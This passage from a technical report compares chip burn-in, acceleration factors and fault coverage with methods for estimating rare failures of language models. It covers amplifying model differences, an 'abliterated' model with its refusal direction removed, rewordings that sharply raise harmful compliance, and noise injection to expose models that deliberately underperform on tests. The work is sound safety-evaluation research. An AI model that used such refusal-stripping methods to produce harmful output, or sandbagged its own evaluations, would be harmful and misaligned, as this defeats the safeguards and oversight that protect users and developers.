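Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were too low only 34% of the time. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the method's forecasts are usually too high by splitting the forecast error into parts. One part comes from fitting a line to a few top scores and extending it, which on average raises the forecast for almost any practical choice of sample sizes, whatever the model. Another comes from curvature in the tail. If high scores become rare faster than the line implies, the forecast is too high, but if they become rare more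 slowly, the curvature offsets some of the upward bias.

The dangerous error is to miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose one query in 5,000 belongs to a type that often makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 queries in deployment would contain about 20. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them doesn't account for the rare type. The estimated failure rate can then be far too low, even if the line fits those scores very well.

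Schwarzer and Niekum try to solve this by training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. At first, models often became predictable by getting worse, because when a forecast is too high, raising the actual risk also reduces the error. The researchers therefore block any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task.

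The training was tested on a language model that has to keep a one-token password secret and on a small navigation game with hazards. In both, the pool of tasks included a rare, difficult type that a small test set would usually miss. The training substantially reduced forecast errors on new sets of tasks without harming performance on the main task. Compared with ordinary training on the same tasks, it made the models about as safe and gave better forecasts.

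But the difficult type was in the training pools, so the experiments don't show that this works for a type of failure nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed a million real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly between scores, such as answer length and toxicity, and between sample sizes, so a straight line that works for one kind of failure may not work for another.

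### What each method takes for granted

All these methods replace observed failures with assumptions. The comparison with circuits below is this report's own.

| Method | What it needs | How it can go wrong without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling on circuits | A known distribution of variations | The proposal misses a group of failures |
| Importance sampling on answers | The model's weights and a reliable judge | The altered model fails in different ways from the original |
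| Splitting | A score for near misses | The samples never reach a separate group of failures |
| Extrapolating from activations | A correct description of how activations vary | The description is wrong for rare activations |
| Forecasting from the top ten scores | Test queries like those in use, and a straight tail | The test contains no example of a rare type of failure |

A circuit designer usually has a known distribution of physical variations and a measurable margin, such as the write delay. The delay also tends to change fairly smoothly with the variations, so cells that almost fail show where the failures are. Language models often have no such margin. We can't tell from a firm refusal whether a slightly different prompt would have made the model comply, and Angell and colleagues' rewordings suggest that small changes in wording can have large effects.

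Even for circuits, the known distribution is only a model of how manufacturing varies. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a point about 6.4 standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. If the real variations were 5% larger than the designer assumed, the true probability would be about seven times higher, and no number of simulations based on the designer's assumption would reveal the error.

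For a fixed query, testers of language models have an advantage over circuit designers because they can compute the exact probability of any answer from the weights. But they usually don't know the distribution of queries. In the example where a rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28, suppose only one user in 10,000 chose the worse wording and everyone else used the original. The worse wording would still account for more than 99% of the harmful answers, so even a very precise estimate for the original wording would be about 1/200 of the real failure rate.

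## What does burn-in reveal, and can a model be stressed in the same way?

Importance sampling makes failures common inside a simulation. Once chips are made, engineers can also make real failures happen sooner by running the chips hotter and at a higher voltage than customers will. They use this stress to weed out weak chips before shipping and, in separate tests, to estimate how long the others will last. Researchers have begun to do something similar with language models, altering them until a rare behaviour becomes common enough to measure.

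### Why new chips fail more often

The failure rate of ageing chips is measured over time, with each trial being one hour of operation by a chip that still works. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, gives rough durations for the bathtub curve. The failure rate starts high, typically falls for several weeks to a few months, and then stays roughly level for most of the product's life until parts wear out.

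Engineers often describe one part of the curve at a time with a Weibull distribution. The share of chips that have failed by time t is 1 − e^(−(t/a)^b), and the failure rate is

h(t) = (b/a)(t/a)^(b − 1)

Here a sets the time scale and b is called the shape. The failure rate falls over time if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1, and rises if b is above 1. A shape below 1 therefore suits the early part of the curve, where the failure rate falls. With b = 0.5, the rate after 100 hours is a tenth of the rate after one hour.

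A batch's failure rate can fall because its flawed chips fail first, even if no chip improves with use. Suppose 1% of the chips have a flaw that makes them fail at a rate of one per 1,000 hours of operation, while the rest fail at a rate of one per 100 million hours. At first, the whole batch has about one failure per 100,000 hours of operation. After each chip has run for 3,700 hours, almost 98% of the flawed chips have failed, and the rate among the survivors is about 40 times lower.

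*To Burn-In, or Not to Burn-In* (Suhir, 2019) shows that the overall failure rate initially falls at a speed equal to the variance of the parts' individual failure rates. If all the parts are identical, the variance is zero and burn-in has no weak parts to remove.

### How heat turns five months into two days

A manufacturer can't run every chip for 3,700 hours, or about five months, before selling it. But heat speeds up many of the processes that damage chips, such as chemical reactions and the slow movement of metal atoms. In the Arrhenius model, their speed is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the activation energy. In a simple reaction, E is the energy barrier that atoms have to get over, and more of them have enough energy to do so at higher temperatures.

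Dividing the speed under stress by the speed in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

AF = e^[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV), a normal temperature of 55°C (328.15 K) and a stress temperature of 125°C (398.15 K), E/k is about 8,123 and the difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15 is 0.000536. Their product is 4.35, so the factor is e^4.35, or about 78. This makes 48 hours in the oven equivalent to about five months of normal use. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, uses a factor of 77 for the same temperatures.

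The result depends heavily on E, which NIST puts at anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.5 eV or more, depending on the material and the kind of failure:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor, 55°C to 125°C | What 48 hours stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 24 days |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 5 months |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 2.7 years |

Raising the voltage speeds up some failures further. If the two stresses act independently, engineers multiply their acceleration factors.

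### Removing weak chips and estimating a rate

Burn-in typically lasts up to 10 hours for consumer products, 48 for cars and 96 for aircraft, according to Kurz, Lewitschnig and Pilz (2014), in *Survey of Recent Advanced Statistical Models for Early Life Failure Probability Assessment*. Whether it helps depends on the shape of the failure rate. Suppose 1,000 chips in a million would fail in their first year without burn-in, and burn-in ages every chip by the equivalent of five months. The Weibull formula then gives these numbers per million chips made:

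| Shape, b | Fail during burn-in | Fail in the customer's first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 650 | 540 |
| 1 | 430 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 280 | 1,420 |

If the failure rate is constant, burn-in destroys chips without making the others more reliable. If the rate is rising, burn-in leaves customers with chips that are already partly worn out. Suhir adds that high stress might permanently damage healthy parts, and that it is unclear how much this happens.

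Burn-in is also expensive, so manufacturers try to show that they no longer need it. In an example from Kurz and colleagues, about 100,000 sampled chips go through burn-in without a relevant failure. This shows with 90% confidence that fewer than 23 chips per million would fail early. The calculation is the rule of three, with 2.3 in place of 3 because the confidence level is lower. The manufacturer can then stop burning in every chip. A single failure would normally mean starting the study again, but Kurz and colleagues calculate that if the factory introduces a fix that catches 80% of such failures, testing about 19,100 more chips without a failure is enough to reach the same bound.

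An accelerated life test uses similar stress on a sample of chips to estimate how often the product will fail over many years. In *Understanding of Long-Term Stability and Acceleration Factor*, a Texas Instruments presentation, Lis explains that these longer tests measure the flat part of the bathtub curve. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 1,000 hours at 125°C and none fails. With an acceleration factor of 77, this counts as 77 million hours at 55°C, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one per 26 million hours. If the activation energy were really 0.4 eV, that limit would be more than six times higher.

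Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, separate such tests from harsher ones that engineers use to find weaknesses in a design. After each failure in a harsher test, the engineers have to work out whether it could happen in normal use. One company made a costly effort to remove a weakness that only the extreme stress had produced. Engineers change the product in response to these tests, so the results are a poor basis for predicting its failure rate.

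### When stress causes the wrong failure

Burn-in and life tests both assume that stress speeds up the same process that causes failures in use. NIST calls this true acceleration. Under true acceleration, high stress divides every time to failure by the same factor and leaves the shape b unchanged, so engineers can check for it by comparing results at several stress levels. An ASTM guide to accelerated testing calls the assumption of a shared mechanism "crucial to the validity of the final estimate".

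Each kind of failure has its own acceleration factor, so applying one factor to all of them can give the wrong failure rate. Suppose that at 125°C, 90% of failures come from a process with an activation energy of 1.0 eV and 10% from one with 0.4 eV. Cooling the chip to 55°C slows the first process by a factor of 500 but the second by only 12, so the second causes 82% of failures at that temperature. An engineer who assumed 1.0 eV for all failures would predict about a fifth of the true rate.

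Too much stress can also create new failures. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two currents. A new kind of failure appeared at the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamps. When engineers first included the results from that setting, they calculated physically impossible lifetimes for normal use. The final analysis left those results out.

### Are there weak copies of a model?

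The comparisons between chips and language models in the rest of this section are this report's own.

Burn-in works because some chips are worse than others. Exact copies of a language model have the same weights, so there are no weak copies to remove, and a copy that has answered a billion questions is as reliable as a new one. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the same weights can still produce slightly different token scores when the number format or serving software changes. An operator could therefore screen servers for faulty set-ups, but this would not remove failures caused by the weights themselves.

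Checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training, differ in how often they fail. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that loads data files safely. After six training steps, it wrote code that worked but failed a security test in 25 of 5,824 rollouts (0.43%). After eight steps, it did so in 5 of 50,000 (0.01%). A second fine-tuning run for the same task produced such code in 0.81% of rollouts after six steps. A developer could therefore train several versions, test them all and release the best.

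This would be a much smaller screening programme than a chip maker's, because full training runs of large models are expensive. The developer could also choose a version that was only lucky. Suppose ten versions all fail once in 1,000 queries, and the developer tests each on 3,000. There is a 40% chance that at least one shows no failures, despite being no better than the rest. The developer would have to test the chosen version again on new queries to get a fair estimate of its failure rate. Screening also couldn't help with a failure that all the versions learned from the same training data.

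### Exaggerating what training changed

Accelerated life testing has a closer counterpart. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) looks for unwanted behaviour that training has introduced but that appears too seldom for standard tests to catch. The method runs a model from before the training and one from after it on the same text, takes the score each gives to every possible next token, and exaggerates the difference:

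amplified score = after + α(after − before)

For example, suppose training raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies its odds by about ten. Setting α to 1 applies the same change again and raises the probability to about 9%, while setting α to 2 raises it to about 51%. The program samples every token of the answer from these amplified probabilities.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites, has a section on this method. Amplification on its own is like the harsh tests used to find weaknesses in a design. It can bring out a behaviour, but testers still have to find out whether the unaltered model ever shows it, and how often.

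### Following a line back to the original model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) use amplification to estimate how often rare failures occur in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They started with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an "abliterated" copy with the direction in its internal activity that leads to refusals removed. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, mixes the two models' token scores in proportions set by α. The mixture is the abliterated model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1.

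1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the abliterated model in steps of 0.05. Draw ten answers to the same harmful request at each step, and stop when at least half comply.
2. Move back towards the original, drawing up to 100 answers at each step, until none complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

If 20% of answers comply at α = 0.5, 2% at 0.6 and 0.2% at 0.7, each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten. If that trend continues to α = 1, the original model would give two compliant answers in a million.

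Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had never complied with in 100 attempts. They split the requests by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts, then measured how well different methods could tell the two groups apart. Logit Path Extrapolation matched simple counting while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

This result shows that the method can rank requests, but not how accurate the individual estimates are. A single false flag from the judge in 100,000 answers would also put a request in the wrong group. The method did better than importance sampling too, but the comparison used a version that drew its samples directly from the abliterated model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights stable.

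### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues get the line from a single level of amplification. Their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), reverses the effect of safety training. On their scale, α = −1 is the safety-trained model, α = 0 is the model before that training, and positive values push the model further in the unsafe direction.

They first tried fitting a line to the failure rates at several levels of amplification on their example of comparing secret tokens in code. They ran 1,024 rollouts at each of α = 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. Extending the line gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both versions, with 87 times fewer rollouts. But they had chosen the four levels by eye, and they say that part of the agreement was luck.

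ALE makes the choice without using a judge. At each of a range of levels, it draws a small batch of answers, usually 128, and compares how probable they are with and without amplification. The average of

ln(amplified probability / unamplified probability)

is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has moved. If amplification only shifted probability from good answers to failures, the divergence would level off at −ln q once every answer failed, where q is the failure rate at α = 0. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 11.5. Amplification also changes which good and bad answers appear, so the divergence can't reveal q. But it does show roughly where the logarithm of the failure rate climbs steadily and where it starts to flatten. ALE goes to the top of the last steady stretch, which was α = 4.5 in the example.

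A judge then labels about 1,000 new answers at that level. In one such batch, 124 of 1,024 were failures, or 12%. The slope of the line comes from the failures themselves. For each failing answer, the two models' token probabilities show how fast the logarithm of its probability grows as α increases. The average over the sampled failures estimates the slope, s, because the failure rate is just the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. The estimate for any other level β is

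P(β) = P(α*) e^(s(β − α*))

where α* is the level that the tester measured. If s were 2 in this example, the failure rate would be about one in 67,000 before the safety training and one in 500,000 after it. A slope of 1.8 would make the first estimate 2.5 times higher, so small errors in the slope matter over long distances.

Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. The table compares ALE with importance sampling on the same batch of answers, and with importance sampling that uses extra labelled answers to choose the level. An error of 1 is perfect, and a larger spread means more estimates that are far off.

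| | Short expressions: typical error | Spread | Whole functions: typical error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE's line | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 |
| Importance sampling, same batch | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Importance sampling, extra labels | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 |

Importance sampling with extra labels was the most accurate method on short expressions, but it needed about four times as many labels as ALE.

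Amplification also makes a judge's false flags matter less. When a failure is rare, false flags can outnumber the real cases. A false-flag rate of one in 1,000 changes a measured failure rate of 12% by less than one percentage point.

### How far is too far?

More amplification produces more failures to learn from, but a failure rate can't go above 100%. As the rate approaches that limit, its logarithm rises more slowly with amplification, so extending a straight line back from there at the same slope will overestimate the original model's failure rate.

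Extending a straight line to estimate a rare failure rate becomes much less accurate when the line starts from a higher failure rate. Suppose each step of amplification multiplies the odds of failure by ten, and a tester uses the line to estimate the failure rate four steps lower. The estimate is 2.3 times too high if the line starts where 10% of answers fail, and about 170 times too high if it starts where 68% fail.

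One of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests went wrong in this way. ALE chose a level at which 698 of 1,024 answers failed, and the line would have overestimated the two checkpoints' rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. Importance sampling on the same answers estimated both rates to within 6%. After seeing the direct count for this case, the researchers added a rule that ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the answers fail. This case is not included in the 41.

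In a separate experiment on 35 targets, setting α one unit above the chosen level left only 6 estimates within a factor of three. Setting it two units below left 29, although four targets had no estimate because the samples contained too few failures or gave an unusable slope. Logit Path Extrapolation also avoids the flat part by using only compliance rates below 50%.

### Different failures under amplification

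An engineer testing chips would also ask whether the amplified model fails in the same way as the original. For whole functions, Reichherzer and colleagues checked how many of the original model's failing programs also appeared among the amplified model's failures. For one fine-tuned checkpoint, none did. Importance sampling can reweight only the failures in its samples, and its estimate was 77 times too low. The estimate from ALE's line was only 31% too high.

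That is a good result for the line, but it's hard to explain why it worked. The amplified failures could still be relevant if different programs contained the same mistake, but in the data-loading task the mistakes themselves differed. Training had taught the model to use a safe loading function. At steps eight and nine, all the failing programs in the direct counts used that function but didn't catch an error, so failing the security test didn't show that they were unsafe to run. The amplified model presumably made the original mistake of using the unsafe function more often.

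ALE's estimate for step eight was within 14% of the direct count, which contained just five failures. Its estimate for step nine was too low by a factor of about eight. Chip engineers separate failures by type before they extrapolate, and testers of language models could do the same. Here, that would have given separate rates for unsafe loading and uncaught errors, and the developer would probably care much more about the first.

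### Adding random noise

Testers can also disturb a model without knowing which behaviour they are looking for, by adding small random numbers to its weights or activations. One use is to look for a model that deliberately does badly on a test. Noise usually makes a model less accurate. But if the model's ability is spread over many weights and its deliberate underperformance depends on a delicate mechanism, the right amount of noise might disrupt that mechanism first and raise the score.

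A higher score can also be a false alarm. Suppose an honest model gets 60% of questions right, and mild noise doesn't change its accuracy. A tester tries 20 noise settings with 200 new questions each. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will typically be about 6 points above the true accuracy by chance. The tester should repeat the best setting on new questions, and run the same search on a model known to be honest.

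Noise can also create new failures, as the extreme setting did in the diode test. A damaged model may produce a dangerous answer that the intact one would never give, so a harmful output under noise doesn't prove that the original had a hidden flaw. Testers can treat the output as a lead and look for the same failure in the unaltered model, but finding it there doesn't show how often it occurs.

Random noise may also be an inefficient way to find what training changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the effects of fine-tuning are concentrated in a small part of the change in weights. Its method keeps only the main direction of that change to isolate implanted behaviour. If a tester adds random noise to a million weights, only about a thousandth of the noise's magnitude will typically lie along any given direction. Noise strong enough to affect the hidden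 behaviour may therefore damage much of the model's other behaviour.

### A physical law and an observed straight line

Arrhenius found his formula by observation in the late 1800s, and Henry Eyring later gave a physical theory for the effect of temperature on reactions. The formula therefore has some physical basis, but a chip is much more complicated than a single reaction. Escobar and Meeker call it a strong assumption that one step controls the speed of the whole process, and say that engineers usually can't verify it completely. They quote the engineer R. A. Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but dismissed much larger ones as "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". The factor of 78 is well above the 10 he considered reasonable.

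Nothing comparable explains the straight line in the logarithm of a model's failure rate. Amplification does change the log-odds between any two possible next tokens in a straight line, because that is how the method defines it. But a failure can involve dozens of tokens and take many forms. Reichherzer and colleagues work out how much the line bends at any point:

curvature = Var(G) − mean(V)

G is the rate at which a failing answer's log-probability grows, and V is the sum, over the answer's tokens, of how much the effect of amplification varies between possible next tokens. Both are calculated over failing answers only. The first term bends the line upwards because the failures that respond most strongly gradually come to dominate, just as the process with the higher activation energy does in a hot chip. The second term bends it downwards, so the line is straight only where the two cancel.

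Testers can estimate this curvature at the level they measured but not along the rest of the path. In the secret-token example, the fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away from α = 4.5. A constant curvature of only 0.1 over that distance would make the estimate wrong by a factor of 4.5.

When Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates against KL divergence for six fine-tuned versions of the same model, on the same prompt, the curves roughly coincided as the failure rate changed about 10,000-fold. This suggests the divergence could serve as a common scale of stress, as temperature does for chips, at least for one model and one kind of failure.

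Model testers can also check some of their extrapolations much sooner than chip makers can. A chip maker can't delay selling a chip for ten years to see whether a prediction was right, but a tester can run a small unaltered model 100,000 times and count the failures. So far, these checks cover harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B and short pieces of code from Qwen3-8B, with failure rates down to about one in 100,000 for fixed prompts. Checking an estimate of one in a billion would take around 100 billion rollouts.

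## Why do defective chips pass factory tests, and what catches them later?

Chips go through burn-in and other tests before they reach customers, but some defective chips pass them all. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers can receive about 10³⁸ pairs, so no factory can check every one. Test engineers instead list the flaws a chip might have and look for inputs that would expose them. How many defective chips they miss depends on how closely the list matches the flaws that really occur, and Google's experience suggests the match is poor.

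### Fault models and fault coverage

A fault model is a simplified description of what a defect does to a circuit. The stuck-at model assumes that one wire always carries a 0 or always carries a 1, whatever it should carry. For example, an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, has three wires. Each could be stuck at 0 or 1, so the gate has six possible faults under this model.

| Inputs | Right output | Faults that would change the output |
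|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | First input stuck at 0, second input stuck at 0, output stuck at 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | First input stuck at 1, output stuck at 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | Second input stuck at 1, output stuck at 1 |

Fault coverage is the share of faults in the model that a set of tests would expose. The first two tests cover five of the six faults, or 83%, and all three together cover 100%. For a real chip, software searches for inputs that expose as many faults as possible. In a scan test, extra wiring lets the tester load these inputs directly into the chip's internal circuits and read out the results. Factories also run system-level tests, in which the chip executes ordinary software.

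Full coverage can still miss defects that the fault model leaves out. Suppose a flaw makes the AND gate slow to change its output. A tester who applies each pair of inputs and waits will see three right answers, but the gate will fail at full speed. Engineers have added fault models for delays and for flaws inside a chip's standard building blocks. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are still too inaccurate. It cites an estimate for defects whose effects don't depend on timing or on earlier inputs. For over 90% of the chips that tests caught with such defects, the inputs required by the fault model couldn't explain the detection, so the tests mostly caught these chips by luck.

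### From coverage to defective parts per million

A standard formula links fault coverage to the number of defective chips shipped. Suppose a chip has N possible faults, each present independently with probability p. The yield Y, the share of chips without any fault, is then (1 − p)^N. If the tests cover a share T of the faults, a chip passes when it has none of the covered ones, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(TN), or Y^T. Every good chip passes, so good chips make up Y/Y^T of those that pass. The rest are defective, and their share is

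1 − Y^(1 − T)

With a yield of 90% and coverage of 99%, this is 1 − 0.9^0.01, or about 1,050 defective parts per million.

| Fault coverage | Defective parts per million, 90% yield | Defective parts per million, 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,250 | 34,100 |
| 99% | 1,050 | 6,900 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 690 |
| 99.99% | 11 | 69 |

The formula can be wrong in either direction. If flaws cluster, so that a bad chip usually has several, the tests will catch more bad chips than the formula predicts. If many real defects fall outside the fault model, the tests will catch fewer. The formula also leaves out early-life failures, in which a chip works when tested but fails soon afterwards.

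### What Google found in its data centres

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres are eventually found to be test escapes. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million, or fewer. The formula gives Google's rate for a yield of 90% and a fault coverage of only 95%, although some of Google's escapes were early-life failures that better coverage wouldn't have caught.

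About 1,000 chips per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but its output is wrong. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement over four generations. These numbers are lower limits, because Google's tests also miss some defective chips. The generations aren't strictly comparable, since the older platforms have been in use longer.

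Such a chip makes errors much more often than radiation disturbs healthy ones, but still too rarely for a short factory test to be likely to catch one. In Google's system-level tests, the median rate for known bad processors was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. Manufacturers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than several minutes. At the median rate, running the same tests for five minutes would expose a bad chip about once in 15,000 attempts.

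Machine-learning accelerators, the chips that train and run neural networks, were defective at a similar rate. Google measured this rate by checking 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs. If one accelerator in 1,000 is defective, a cluster of 10,000 would contain about ten, which together would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

For one widely used server platform, Mitra and colleagues report how Google found the machines with defective chips. Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed:

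| Method | Defective machines found, per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 479 | 12% |
| Later tests, in spare time or with the machine offline | 1,099 | 29% |
| System health and forensics | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks built into the services that use the machines | 393 | 10% |

The tests before deployment lasted a few days, far longer than any factory test, yet 88% of the defective machines passed them. Forensics, which found the most defective machines, means looking for suspicious patterns in crashes and other odd events. One rule flags a core if the operating system's kernel (its central program) crashes at least five times within 30 days, with at least 80% of the crashes on that core and at least three different functions involved. A flaw in the silicon usually affects one core but can disturb many functions, while a software bug tends to crash the same function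 repeatedly. Of the cores this rule flagged, more than 70% corrupted data in further tests, fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest were unclear.

Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for a full diagnosis. It chooses the ones that seem most worth studying, so the results don't describe all test escapes:

- In 36% of cases, the manufacturer found nothing wrong.
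- 29% were early-life failures. These chips failed tests they had passed earlier, despite burn-in.
- In 18%, the manufacturer discovered a gap in its tests and closed it.
- In 10%, the manufacturer knew of the gap but hadn't managed to write a test for it.
- 7% suffered damage on the way from Google's machines to the manufacturer's.

A chip in the first group may still be defective. Manufacturers often can't run a customer's full software, for technical and legal reasons, so they repeat their own tests in a wider range of conditions. Defective chips often pass again. In other cases, the cause is a design bug, or Google sent several chips because it couldn't tell which one was at fault. Only the 18% led directly to a better test.

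### The missing files at Facebook

A single test escape can do a lot of damage before anyone suspects the hardware. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files went missing from a database at Facebook, now Meta. The files were stored compressed, and before unpacking one, the software calculated its size and skipped it if the size was zero. One machine sometimes calculated a size of zero for files that weren't empty, and its logs showed no sign of trouble.

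The errors seemed random while the program did several things in parallel, but became repeatable when engineers reduced it to a single sequence of steps. Core 59 of the processor always calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0, when it should be 156. It also failed on 1.1⁶⁸. It gave the right answers for 1.1⁵², which is 142, and for 1.1⁷⁸. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to start from 430,000 lines of machine-level code.

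Over more than 18 months, Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data. That rate roughly matches Google's estimate of one in 1,000.

### Running each instruction twice

Data centres often look for bad chips by running a program and comparing its output with the right answer, calculated on a healthy machine. Some tests do a calculation and then reverse it, for example by encrypting and decrypting a message, much as a mirror circuit does on a quantum processor. Most ordinary programs can't be used for either kind of test, because they have no fixed output or can't run in reverse.

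*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a tool that inserts a second copy of individual instructions into a program and compares the two results. This can expose a defect because a defective chip often doesn't make the same mistake twice. To show why, the paper fixes one signal in a simulated processor at 1, so that it always reports an input as ready, and runs the same multiplication twice in a row. The first multiplication started before its input had arrived and used a zero instead. The input had arrived by the time the second one started, so its result was correct.

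In a test on over 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or confirmed to be defective, the tool detected 100. Its checks found 39% more defective servers than checks of the same programs' final output. Many of the 3,000 were only suspected of being defective, so we can't tell what share of defective servers the tool catches.

The results also help explain why factory tests miss these chips. Only one of the defective servers made errors in tests of a single instruction. The others made errors only when running longer sequences, in some cases whole programs. The sequence of instructions before an error mattered most, and neither a particular input nor heavy use of an instruction was enough to predict the error. One defect often affected several types of instruction, at rates that differed by up to a factor of a million.

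The tool can't detect an instruction that always gives the same wrong result for the same inputs. Facebook's core 59 may have had such a fault, since it returned 0 every time in the shortened program. Data centres therefore still need tests with known answers.

They also have more time for testing than a factory does. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built versions of a system that stores scan tests outside the processor and runs them while the machine is in service. Mitra and colleagues estimate that the system uses about 1% of the chip's area and 1% of its power, and slows the chip by about 3%. But longer scan tests still depend on fault models, so the researchers also call for better models.

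### What could coverage mean for a network?

The chip papers don't discuss how language models behave, so the comparisons from here on are this report's own.

A chip's design lists every wire, so engineers can count the possible faults in a fault model and the share that a test exposes. Software testers have a simpler measure, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a set threshold for at least one test input.

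Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor guide to test quality. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated sets of test inputs with increasing neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects. Their inputs also looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

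The AND gate shows one reason to expect this. Setting both inputs to 1 puts a 1 on every wire, so this single test is complete by a measure like neuron coverage, yet it misses three of the six faults. Fault coverage is stricter because a fault counts as covered only if, during a test, it would change an output whose correct value the tester knows. Usually, nobody knows the correct value for a single neuron in a language model.

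To measure something closer to fault coverage, developers could train copies of a model to have known unwanted behaviours, run their usual tests on each copy, and count how many of the behaviours the tests detect. If the tests detected 45 of 50, coverage would be 90%. This figure would have the same weakness as coverage of stuck-at faults, since implanted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that arise by accident.

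### Replaying real conversations before release

Another approach is to test a model on what its users will ask. Chip manufacturers can rarely test this way because they don't have their customers' software, but chatbot developers have records of real conversations. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses these records to estimate how often a new model will misbehave.

Williams and colleagues draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed. They keep each conversation up to that message, delete the old model's answer, and have the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders label the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of answers with each label is the forecast. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. After the release,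 the team repeats the measurements on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, although they revised those forecasts once after the release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

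### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

A developer may care more about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test, called Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gives 27 changes to predict:

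| | Deployment Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Right direction, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The second row is a better guide to what a developer can expect, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong involved extremism. It scored every model at 0.0% for extremist content, and two tests that find no failures can't show whether the failure rate changed. In real use, the rate rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of all three extremism changes.

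The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, its forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average. Rates changed at least 1.5-fold for 11 of the 20, and the simulation's forecast was closer for 8 of those. It is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for refining estimates of stable rates.

### The rarest behaviour it can measure

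OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a behaviour at that limit would have occurred 12,500 times a day. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including even one case of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

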